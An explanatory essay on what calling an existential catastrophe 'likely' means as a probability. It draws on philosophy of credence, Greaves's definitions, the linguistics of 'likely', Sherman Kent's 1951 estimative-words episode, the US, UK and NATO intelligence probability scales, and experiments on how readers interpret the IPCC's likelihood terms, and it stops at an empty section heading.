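# What "catastrophe is likely" means as a probability, and how to elicit one from researchers

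## Credences, catastrophe and three readings of "likely"

People who study threats to humanity's long-term survival often state their conclusions in words instead of numbers, typically in sentences like "an existential catastrophe this century is likely." An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Many of the people who worry about one are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Two people can agree that such a catastrophe is likely when one has a probability of 10% in mind and the other 80%, without either misunderstanding the word.

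Before anyone can assign a probability to "catastrophe is likely", the speaker has to specify which events count as the catastrophe, when the period ends, what the estimate assumes, and whose degree of belief it reports. The word "likely" is a further difficulty, because English speakers use it in at least three ways.

### What a credence is

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a researcher, Ana, has a credence of 0.1, or 10%, that an existential catastrophe will happen by the end of 2100. She could also express this belief as odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Her odds are 0.1 divided by 0.9, or one to nine.

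Ana's number means little unless she states the period it covers. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% risk over the next 75 years is equivalent to about 1.4% over the next decade and roughly 75% over the next thousand years. She could give any of these figures to express the same belief.

Ana's probability of catastrophe also depends on what she assumes. A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another happens. Ana might think there is a 60% chance that by 2100 someone will build AI systems that outperform people at almost all work, and put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if that happens and 2.5% if it doesn't. Her overall credence is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.1, or 10%. A colleague who says "15%", assuming that such systems arrive, may agree with her on every point.

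When Ana works through the arguments on her own, she arrives at 20%, which is her independent impression. She knows that several colleagues whose judgement she respects are nearer 5%, and after giving their views some weight she settles on 10%, her all-things-considered credence. She could honestly give either number when asked "what's your probability?" The difference matters most to anyone who collects such answers, because people's all-things-considered credences have already moved towards each other's views, so averaging them counts some opinions more than once.

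### Probabilities for an event that happens once

If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing white is 40%, and anyone can check this by drawing repeatedly and counting. This century happens only once, so nobody can observe how often it ends in catastrophe. People who define probability as a long-run frequency therefore conclude that a numerical probability of catastrophe is meaningless.

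The blogger Scott Alexander replies to them in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. His first point is that percentages are more precise than words. An expert might call both a crewed trip to Pluto by 2050 and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy "very unlikely", but a percentage lets her show that one is far less likely than the other. He then compares a fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias, and an unfamiliar process whose results are sorted into two arbitrary bins. The right probability for either outcome is 50% in all three cases, although the observer knows a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unfamiliar process. A credence gives only the balance between outcomes, so anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it has to ask separately.

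We can check credences by their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. If Ana gives 17% to each of a hundred unrelated claims and about 17 of them come true, she is well calibrated at that level. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record on political and business questions.

This answers the charge of meaninglessness, but it does less to show that anybody's probability of extinction is a good one. A record on impeachments and elections is some evidence about a forecaster's judgement, but those questions have precedents and resolve within a few years, whereas nobody can build up a record of forecasting human extinctions. Alexander grants that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about politics. He also claims that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world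 should say 50%, which seems wrong, or at least incomplete. Splitting the probability evenly between "AI destroys the world", "AI does lasting harm short of that" and "AI does no lasting harm" gives the first a probability of one in three. Both the number and the use of the word "likely" depend on how one divides the possibilities.

### Which events count

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys existing definitions and finds that they describe different events. Even the simplest, human extinction, needs qualifying. Humanity will end at some point, if only with the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can count as the catastrophe. And if intelligent, sentient successors replaced *Homo sapiens* and flourished, nothing important would necessarily be lost. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of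 intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

That leaves out futures that longtermists fear about as much. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level for good, or a totalitarian government might take permanent control of the world. To include such cases, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, whose definitions are the most widely used, define existential catastrophe in terms of the destruction of humanity's potential. Greaves asks what "potential" means. Her "narrow escape hatch" case is a problem for reading it as the value of the best future still possible. In this case, a global dictatorship takes over and will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that a revolt succeeds. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has barely changed, yet most people would call the takeover an existential catastrophe.

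Greaves therefore prefers a definition in terms of expected value, the average value of the possible futures with each weighted by its probability. On her account, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value for good. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

E(V, p) − E(V, p_C) > α × [E(V, p) − E(V, p_X)].

Here V is the value of the future and p is the evaluator's probability distribution. p_C is that distribution supposing that C happens, and p_X is that distribution supposing that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The constant α is the "large fraction", and Greaves says that both 90% and 50% would be reasonable values. If immediate extinction is scored at 0 and the present outlook at 100, an event that lowers the outlook by 60 points is an existential catastrophe when α is 50% but not when it is 90%.

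These choices change the number a lot. Suppose that Ana's 10% consists of a 3% chance of extinction, a 2% chance of an irreversible collapse, and a 5% chance of a dictatorship that humanity has a small chance of escaping. She should answer 3% if asked about extinction, 5% if asked about lost potential, in the sense of the best future still possible, and 10% if asked about lost expected value. Greaves thinks that "potential", properly understood, means the same as expected value. The last two answers would then be the same, provided that speaker and listener both understand the word her way.

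Under her definition, whether an event is an existential catastrophe also depends on somebody's evidence. In her "secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship has made itself permanent with advanced AI, and only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes for recovery until they discover the truth. If one simply updates on the discovery, expected value collapses at that moment, and the discovery itself qualifies as the catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the takeover was the catastrophe, so she defines catastrophe by what the discovery would cause rather than what it would reveal. The probabilities still depend on an evaluator's evidence, however, so two people with different evidence can disagree about whether an event is an existential catastrophe.

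### "Likely" as a word of degree

Suppose that Ana and her listener have agreed on all of this. They still need a rule for when a probability deserves the word.

Linguists class "likely" as a gradable adjective, like "tall". One outcome can be more likely than another, or very likely, whereas a non-gradable adjective such as "dead" doesn't normally take "very". Klecha, in *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals*, counted uses in a corpus and found "likely" in the comparative 18% of the time, against 9% for gradable adjectives in general and 0.18% for "possible". The standard for "tall" depends on context, so a boy can be tall for a seven-year-old but short for a basketball player. Seth Yalcin and Daniel Lassiter analyzed "likely" in the same way, so that an event E is likely if its probability reaches a standard s that varies with the context.

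In *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure*, Lassiter identifies the underlying scale with ordinary numerical probability. Klecha reports that, on this view, "possible" means a probability above 0, "certain" means a probability of 1, and "likely" means a probability above a movable standard between the two.

One reason to use numbers is that accounts of "likely" without them have tended to allow bad inferences. With a fair die, a six is at least as likely as a one, and at least as likely as a two, but it is not at least as likely as "a one or a two". Holliday and Icard (2013) report that Yalcin found that the standard older theory handled comparisons using "at least as likely as" poorly, though they leave open whether the meaning of "likely" requires numerical probability.

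Klecha disputes part of Lassiter's account. A cup can be completely full or half full, but "completely likely" and "half likely" sound wrong, so he concludes that the scale for "likely" has no built-in end points. He also puts "certain" on a separate scale of confidence. If Paul's victory could not be less likely, then his defeat could not be more likely, but if Obama's victory could not be less certain, it doesn't follow that his defeat is certain. Klecha still accepts the movable standard, and neither account fixes s at one half.

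### Three standards

**More probable than not.** The most familiar standard sets s at one half or above. Research on how people translate words into numbers supports this standard for yes-or-no questions. *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) puts the usual equivalent of "likely" at around 70%, and official tables that match words to probabilities also place it above one half. Ana, at 10%, does not meet this standard.

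**More probable than its rivals, or than one would expect.** Teigen and his colleagues found that the 70% figure no longer held when there were more than two outcomes. In their first study, they described the costs of a Norwegian road project to 220 people. Those who saw the probability curve gave almost the same range whether they were asked about "likely" costs (about £87 million to £132 million) or "most likely" ones (£91 million to £136 million). Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, describes another of the experiments, in which 79% of participants called a narrow band of costs in the middle of the distribution "likely" although it had a 16% chance. Few would say the same of bands in the tails that also covered 16%.

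How certain people feel about an outcome can depend on how the alternatives are divided, even when the outcome's probability stays the same. Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, asked people to imagine holding three raffle tickets while either seven others held one each or one other person held seven. The chance of winning is 30% in both cases, and participants' numerical estimates hardly differed, but their verbal expressions of certainty did. In related studies, participants' feelings of concern and choices also differed.

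*Talking about probability* (2015), a conference abstract, describes a version with 425 participants and an urn of 100 balls, each marked with a contestant's name. With 40 balls for contestant A, people accepted "the winner is probably A" more readily when more contestants shared the other 60. A model in which the standard for "probable" is whatever best conveys the speaker's belief fitted the answers better (a correlation of 0.94) than the simplest rule, that "probable" means more than an equal share (0.88).

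Whether Ana passes depends on what she compares the catastrophe with. Its probability is 10%, against 90% for "no catastrophe". But a listener who imagines a dozen possible courses for the century, with none of the others above 9%, will find catastrophe the most probable one. Windschitl and Young (2001) found that the effect of dividing the remaining probability among several alternatives was reliable, but smaller when the outcome in question was the least probable on the list.

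The comparison can also be with an earlier expectation. Teigen cites work in which the choice of phrase depended on how a probability contrasted with a previous one. Someone who had assumed a risk of one in a thousand may call catastrophe "likely" on seeing Ana's figure, which is a hundred times higher.

**Probable enough to act on.** An engineer who thinks a dam has a 10% chance of failing tonight would tell the town to leave. On this reading, the probability needed to count as "likely" falls as the stakes rise, because a precaution can be justified at a low probability if the possible loss is large enough. Ana easily meets this standard if she thinks some practical measure would reduce the risk.

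The evidence for this use is more indirect. Teigen and colleagues suggest that a "likely" outcome may be one "we should be prepared for", but their experiments varied how the distribution looked and where an outcome lay in it, not the stakes. Teigen does report that listeners take probability words as recommendations or warnings. People will try a treatment that has "some possibility" of helping but refuse one whose benefit is "somewhat uncertain". When people explained why an activity was risky, they always mentioned how bad the outcome would be and seldom how probable it was. For example, they said that a climber "can" fall and be killed.

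The practical standard is too broad as an account of what "likely" literally means. With all of humanity's future at stake, it would make a one-in-a-million asteroid strike "likely" too, and hardly anyone uses the word that way. The standard works better as an account of what a speaker is trying to convey, which is that people should prepare.

Ana's sentence, though, is about a yes-or-no question, whether the catastrophe will have happened by the end of 2100. The evidence for the more-probable-than-not standard is strongest for questions of this kind. A listener who takes "likely" to mean the usual 70% will attribute to her odds of seven to three, but her odds are one to nine, which is lower by a factor of 21.

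## The 1951 Yugoslavia estimate and the intelligence agencies' word tables

Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to give "likely" a fixed meaning, because their readers may act on a single sentence. Several agencies now prescribe a range of percentages for the word. One early attempt to define it followed a misunderstanding in the spring of 1951.

### A "serious possibility" of invasion

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued NIE-29, a National Intelligence Estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. These estimates give the agencies' joint judgement to the most senior officials in the government. NIE-29 said that the agencies could not tell which course the Kremlin would choose, but thought military and propaganda preparations in the Soviet satellite states were extensive enough that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered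 a serious possibility."

Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had worked on the text. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled that a few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered that his own were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members the same question. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, a 16-fold difference in odds.

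Kent and another board member, the lawyer Max Foster, worried less about the chairman's misreading than about the board's own disagreement. The board members had gone over the estimate together and agreed on its wording without agreeing on a probability. It was the twenty-ninth estimate in about five months, and Kent wondered whether they had really agreed on any of the others.

In the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29*, dated 4 May 1951, the agencies listed twelve new developments, including the arrival of jet aircraft in most of the satellite states and the movement of Bulgarian divisions towards the border. They concluded that these did not show that an attack would take place, but that they gave "added emphasis" to the earlier judgement, and they repeated the phrase "serious possibility" from the March estimate. A reader who had taken that phrase to mean 20% in March could not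 tell whether to move to 25% or to 60%. The invasion never came, but that doesn't settle which board member was right, because even at odds of 65 to 35 in favour, an attack fails to happen about one time in three.

### Kent's table

Kent and Foster started with the word "possible". Analysts often have to report something important when they can say only that it is neither certain nor impossible. Kent wanted to reserve "possible", with no adjective, for those cases. In a ten-horse race, he wrote, it is possible that any horse will win, even the one with three legs, but there the evidence allows a person to quote odds. He objected to "serious possibility" because it suggests odds without giving them.

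For events whose likelihood analysts could judge, the two men first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They soon gave this up because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions, and the words could not have conveyed them to readers anyway. On their second attempt, they started with the numbers and used only five steps between impossibility (0%) and certainty (100%).

| Phrase | Probability | Resulting range |
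|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

Kent accepted "likely" as a synonym for "probable", so it covered roughly 63% to 87%. Under this table, the board member who gave the lowest odds of an attack on Yugoslavia would have had to write "probably not", while Kent would have written "probable". The table has small gaps, for example between 12% and 20%, and Kent did not follow it exactly. He told readers that "unlikely" meant about a 25% chance, although he listed the word under "probably not", at 30%.

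One of Kent's footnotes matters more for catastrophes. An analyst who thinks there is a 30% chance of something grave has to call it "improbable" or "unlikely" under the table, and Kent saw that this would sound much more dismissive than she intended. He could only suggest using a few more words. Ana's 10% chance of existential catastrophe would be called "almost certainly not", and few people would prepare for a danger described that way.

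### The poets and the mathematicians

Kent called the colleagues who resisted him "poets" and placed himself among the "mathematicians". The poets thought a writer could convey only a general sense of speculative matters, and one told Kent he was trying to give language a bogus precision. They also wanted to keep phrases like "may well" and "distinctly possible". If an analyst writes that Khrushchev "may well" have had some plan in mind, the evidence might not support "probably", but deleting "well" seems to lose something. Kent agreed, and said the lost meaning was a suggestion of odds that the writer was unwilling to state. He thought people liked such phrases because they sound definite but spare the writer responsibility for the estimate.

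He did concede that the poets had one strong argument. There are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and those readers will miss the precise meaning of a carefully chosen "probably".

A few offices pasted the table on their walls, and some people wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others ignored it or laughed. Foster left early on, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for pestering his colleagues. Analysts kept adding synonyms, such as "we believe" and "we doubt", and nobody would tell the head of the CIA to remove a phrase he had just written in. People who favored fixed meanings also disagreed about what those meanings should be. Photo-interpreters used "possible" to mean roughly what Kent meant by "probable", and their "probable" was close to his "almost certain".

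David Wark, who consulted Kent about the problem, tried to find out how much agreement already existed about what expressions of likelihood meant. His paper *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports replies from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts' questionnaire listed 41 expressions. For each one, analysts chose a percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten or marked it "Not Applicable". Wark counted a consensus on an expression when at least 70% of respondents gave an answer within 10 points of the most common one.

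Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. For "likely", the most common answer was 70%, and 83% of the analysts were within 10 points of it. The share within 10 points of the most common answer was 90% for "probably" and 99% for "almost certainly". "Serious possibility" failed badly. Its most common answer was 60%, but only 49% of the analysts were within 10 points of it, and most answers were spread between 25% and 95%.

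So the phrase that had caused the trouble in 1951 was unusually bad, and the ordinary meaning of "likely" was already fairly stable within this profession. But Wark counted any answer from 60% to 80% as agreement, which is a generous range, and about one analyst in six still fell outside it. He also suspected that many people who disliked numerical definitions had not returned the questionnaire.

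### The American and British tables today

Kent's idea came back after the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 Iraq war. As Dhami and Mandel (2021) recount in *Words or numbers*, intelligence organizations then introduced rules for communicating probability, and virtually all chose an ordered list of terms with a numerical range for each. The American list is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which goes back to a version Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives its current ranges.

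| US term (ICD 203) | US range | UK term (Probability Yardstick) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
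| **Likely, probable** | **55–80%** | **Likely or probable** | **about 55–75%** |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

"Likely" begins at about 55% in both the American and British tables. It ends at 80% in the American table and at about 75% in the British one, where the next band starts at about 80%. An American analyst who puts the probability of an event at 78% writes "likely", while a British analyst has to round up or down before choosing a word.

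The two tables differ more in the middle. A 43% chance is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one, so the same probability suggests opposite conclusions to the reader. The British term also puts an adjective in front of "possibility", which Kent wanted to forbid, although readers can now look up the numbers it stands for. The British yardstick has no term for exactly 50%.

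NATO uses another scale, on which "likely" means 60% to 90%, according to *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). An 85% chance is therefore "likely" for NATO but "very likely" under ICD 203, and a 57% chance is an "even chance" for NATO but "likely" under both ICD 203 and the UK scale.

Ana's 10% would be "very unlikely" in the United States and "highly unlikely" in Britain. Both systems also separate the probability from the analyst's confidence in it, which depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low and state where the remaining uncertainty comes from. Ana could say that catastrophe is very unlikely and, separately, that she has low confidence in the estimate.

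### How much accuracy the words lose

When an analyst reports a 58% probability as "likely", the reader can't distinguish it from 78%. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy forecasts lose this way. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

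Friedman and colleagues' main measure was the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. They scored the original forecasts, replaced each one with the midpoint of the band it fell in, and scored them again. They did this with the ICD 203 bands, seven equal bands, three bands, and two bands. Three bands correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, which analysts often use as if they were probabilities. Two bands correspond to phrases like "we judge", which indicate only that the analyst thinks something is true.

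| Average increase in Brier score | ICD 203 bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters, whom the project identified each year as its most accurate 2%, lost by far the most, partly because their scores were so low that a small absolute change is a large percentage. With seven equal bands, any forecast below about 14% becomes roughly 7%. If someone gives 1% to an event that does not happen, this rounding raises their score from 0.0001 to about 0.005, which is around fifty times worse. The narrower bands at the ends of ICD 203 avoid much of this. The averages also depend on a minority of questions, and the superforecasters' median loss under ICD 203 was only 1.7%.

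Official word scales consistently sacrifice accuracy, as Friedman and colleagues conclude, but for most forecasters the loss under ICD 203 is tiny. Their study is much stronger evidence against confidence levels and "we judge" than against a well-designed table of seven words. It is also evidence against the idea that only mathematicians can use numbers well. Once the researchers had controlled for general accuracy, education and numeracy did not predict who lost information through rounding, but an hour's training in probability and working in a team did.

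The forecasts looked ahead 76 days on average, so the study doesn't show whether anyone can distinguish a 1% risk of extinction over a century from a 4% one. If someone can, using "remote" for both hides a fourfold difference. The method also assumes that readers know the table and take the midpoint of the band, so the measured losses include only those from rounding, not those from misunderstanding.

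### Words against numbers

Misunderstanding can have much worse consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Cuban exiles would succeed at about 30%. Friedman and colleagues relate that the Joint Chiefs' written report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favorable.

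People who prefer words to numbers mostly worry about false precision. The UK government says its analysts avoid figures such as 55% because readers might think them overly precise, when most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. Researchers who decline to give a number for existential risk often give a similar reason. Some people find even the word tables too rigid. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the ICD 203 scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and recalls debates over "likely" and "very likely" that would have made no difference to the reader. The practitioner argues that the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call.

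Mandel and Irwin also mention that words take less effort to produce than numbers, and that they may appeal to analysts because it is harder to show that the analysts were wrong. Several studies have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers.

False precision is a good objection to "63%" but a weak one to "60% to 90%", which is exactly as precise as "likely" under NATO's table. Mandel and Irwin compared the word and the range in an experiment with 1,202 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in other versions, die. The forecast rated that outcome as either likely or unlikely. Some participants saw only the word, some only NATO's numerical range for it, and some both. They then gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst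 meant.

Among people who had seen NATO's full table beforehand, 40% of those given only the word chose a number inside the official range, compared with 69% of those shown the range, with or without the word. With words alone, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, at or near 50%. Nearly a quarter of that group answered exactly 50%, by which they may have meant "I don't know". The scenario may also have encouraged that answer, since the event was *half* of the civilians surviving or dying.

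People who can see "60% to 90%" unsurprisingly tend to pick a number between 60 and 90. The same would happen with a real report, where readers who never look at the table would still see a number in the sentence. Participants could reread the table before answering, and about half did. This helped those who had only the word, but they still did worse than those who had the range. Professionals who use such a table every day might well do better than the public did.

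In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of presenting the ICD 203 ranges on 924 people. Putting the range beside the word improved agreement, as it had in earlier work on the climate panel's scale. Mandel and Irwin re-analysed those results in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* and suggested that agencies could report the ranges without the words.

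Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and that numbers did the reverse. An intelligence analyst who must stay out of policy should therefore prefer numbers. Someone who wants people to prepare for a catastrophe has more reason to prefer words, although she could give the number and then say separately what she thinks people should do.

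The same experiments suggest that numbers do not always help a forecaster's reputation. Collins and Mandel found that when forecasters gave an event a low probability, those who had used numbers kept more credibility if it happened, but those who had used words kept more if it did not. If this carries over to existential risk, Ana may have less credibility with 10% than with words, because the catastrophe will probably not have happened if anyone is around to judge her forecast.

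## The climate panel's "likely" and how readers take it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a harder version of the intelligence agencies' problem because its readers include journalists and voters as well as officials, and few of them will look up a table of definitions. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) points out that the press tends to quote one sentence from each report, the one on whether humans are causing global warming. The panel called it "likely" in 2001 that they are, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013.

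### The panel's scale

Each of these words stands for a range of probabilities. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) gives the scale that the panel recommended for its 2007 report.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% |
| Very likely | above 90% |
| **Likely** | **above 66%** |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
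| Unlikely | below 33% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% |

The panel has also used "more likely than not" for anything above 50% and "extremely likely" for anything above 95%.

The ranges are nested. An event with a 97% probability is "very likely" on this scale, but it is also "likely", because "likely" covers 66% to 100%. Under ICD 203, the American intelligence directive, "likely" stops at 80%. The climate panel's 2007 table was ambiguous, since a reader could also have taken "likely" to mean 67% to 90%. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, note that the panel's guidance for its next assessment specified the wider range. They had no data on how people would react, but suspected that most would find the nested ranges counterintuitive and confusing.

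A reader who knows that the panel could have written "very likely" will probably take "likely" to mean that it was less sure than that. Similarly, someone who says that she has read some of a book usually leads her listener to think that she hasn't finished it, although "some" is true in either case.

Nesting does have an advantage for authors. A scientist may have good evidence that a probability is above two in three but no idea how far above. She can honestly write "likely" under the panel's rule, but she couldn't if the word meant 66% to 90%. The disadvantage is for readers who want a single number. If they take the midpoint, they get 83% from the nested range or 78% from the narrower one, and the scientist didn't mean either.

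### The Illinois experiment

Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how readers interpret these words with 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, with the probability phrase highlighted. One sentence said heat waves and heavy rain were "very likely" to keep becoming more common. For each sentence, participants used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, then the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

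A control group saw only the sentences. A second group could also open the panel's table at any time by clicking a button. Two more groups saw a numerical range printed next to the phrase in every sentence. One saw the panel's own ranges, and the other saw narrower ranges, five or ten percentage points wide, that fell inside the panel's.

| Phrase | Panel's range | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
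|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The typical reading of "likely", 67%, fell just inside the bottom of the panel's range. The typical reading of "very unlikely" was more than three times too high, and no lower than that of "unlikely". Readings also varied widely. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that the panel's authors meant a figure that low.

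Having the table one click away helped little. Only 16% of participants with the table gave a range for "likely" that fell entirely within the panel's range, compared with 8% of those without it. Participants in both groups also put phrases in the wrong order nearly twice each on average, for example by giving "unlikely" a lower number than "very unlikely".

Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better. Best estimates outside the panel's ranges fell from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who put any phrases in the wrong order fell from 64% to 50%. Readers also noticed how wide the printed range was. Those who saw a ten-point range beside "likely" thought the authors could have meant anything within a 19-point span. For those who saw the panel's own range, the span was 32 points. A writer who has grounds for "likely (70–80%)" can therefore convey that precision by printing the range.

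Some drift towards 50% would appear even if readers made only random errors. The panel's "very likely" covers the top tenth of the scale, so any estimate outside that range is too low. Random errors can explain why averages are too moderate, but not why half of the participants put "very unlikely" at 33% or more. The wording may be part of the reason. To get enough sentences with the negative phrases, the researchers rewrote four sentences, and some became double negatives. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves and heavy rain "will not continue to become more frequent." A participant who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

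Ana, the researcher with a 10% credence in existential catastrophe this century, would have to call it "unlikely" on the panel's scale, because "very unlikely" means strictly less than 10%. If her readers are like the people in Illinois, half of them will think she means 33% or more, which is odds of at least one to two, when hers are one to nine. Readers of the panel's words tend to underestimate the probability of near-certain conclusions and overestimate the probability of improbable disasters.

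### The same test in 24 countries

The earlier test sampled only one American campus, so Budescu's team repeated it, first in a national survey in the United States and then around the world. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the international study, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight of the panel's sentences. In one condition, as in the real report, the table of probability ranges was separate from the text. In the other, each phrase had its range beside it.

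In every sample, readers took the phrases to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority put "very likely" above 90%, and the vast majority put it around 70%. Mother Jones reports a mean of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely" from the same line of research. Both figures for "very likely" are well below the 86% median in Illinois. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 62% thinks the panel is giving odds of about 1.6 to one, when it means at least nine to one.

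The printed ranges helped everywhere. For the most extreme phrases, they doubled the share of answers that agreed with the panel's definitions, and they brought readings in different languages closer together. But for all four phrases, and in both formats, fewer than half of the estimates fell inside the official range.

In the American survey, people's interpretations varied with their political ideology and their views on climate change. No consistent pattern of this kind had appeared in Illinois. A reader who doubts that humans are warming the planet may take "very likely" as a weaker claim than a reader who doesn't. Budescu, Por and Broomell found that printing the numbers helped regardless of people's views. This is encouraging for writers on existential risk, whose readers also disagree before they start reading.

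Budescu asked the panel to always print a range next to the phrase and to let authors narrow that range when their evidence allows. He also asked it to redraw the boundaries so that the ranges match ordinary usage and no longer overlap. One of his co-authors writes in Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* that the panel amended its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 paper. But the amended guidelines made the nesting explicit, contrary to Budescu's recommendation that the ranges not overlap.

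### What ranges readers would choose themselves

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, worked out where readers would draw the boundaries. They used the answers of more than 300 Americans in the international study, who had also said what each phrase meant to them on its own.

In the simpler of their two methods, the researchers plotted everyone's best estimates for each phrase and put the boundary between neighboring phrases where the distributions cross. In the other, they used membership functions, which record how well each probability fits a phrase, from 0 ("not at all") to 1 ("absolutely"). For one person, 75% might fit "likely" perfectly, 60% fairly well and 20% not at all. The researchers averaged these functions over the sample and assigned each probability to the phrase that fitted it best.

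| Phrase | Panel's range | From best estimates | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

By the first method, the readers' range for "likely" ends just below where the panel's begins. Ho and colleagues then tested the readers' ranges on British and Australian participants. Between 40% and 50% of the participants' estimates fell inside the readers' ranges, compared with 27% and 25% inside the panel's, although the participants could consult the panel's table.

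The comparison somewhat favors the new ranges, because a "very likely" that covers 35 percentage points will include more answers than one that covers ten, whatever people think the phrase means. The method also had only four phrases to cover the whole scale. None of them fell between "unlikely" and "likely", so one of those two had to include the region around 50%, which is why "likely" came to include 45%. So the result doesn't show that Americans ordinarily call a 45% chance "likely".

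A table that matched ordinary usage would also be less informative. If "very likely" started at 65%, readers couldn't tell whether scientists were 70% or 95% sure that humans were warming the planet unless the scientists added a number.

### Base rates and severity

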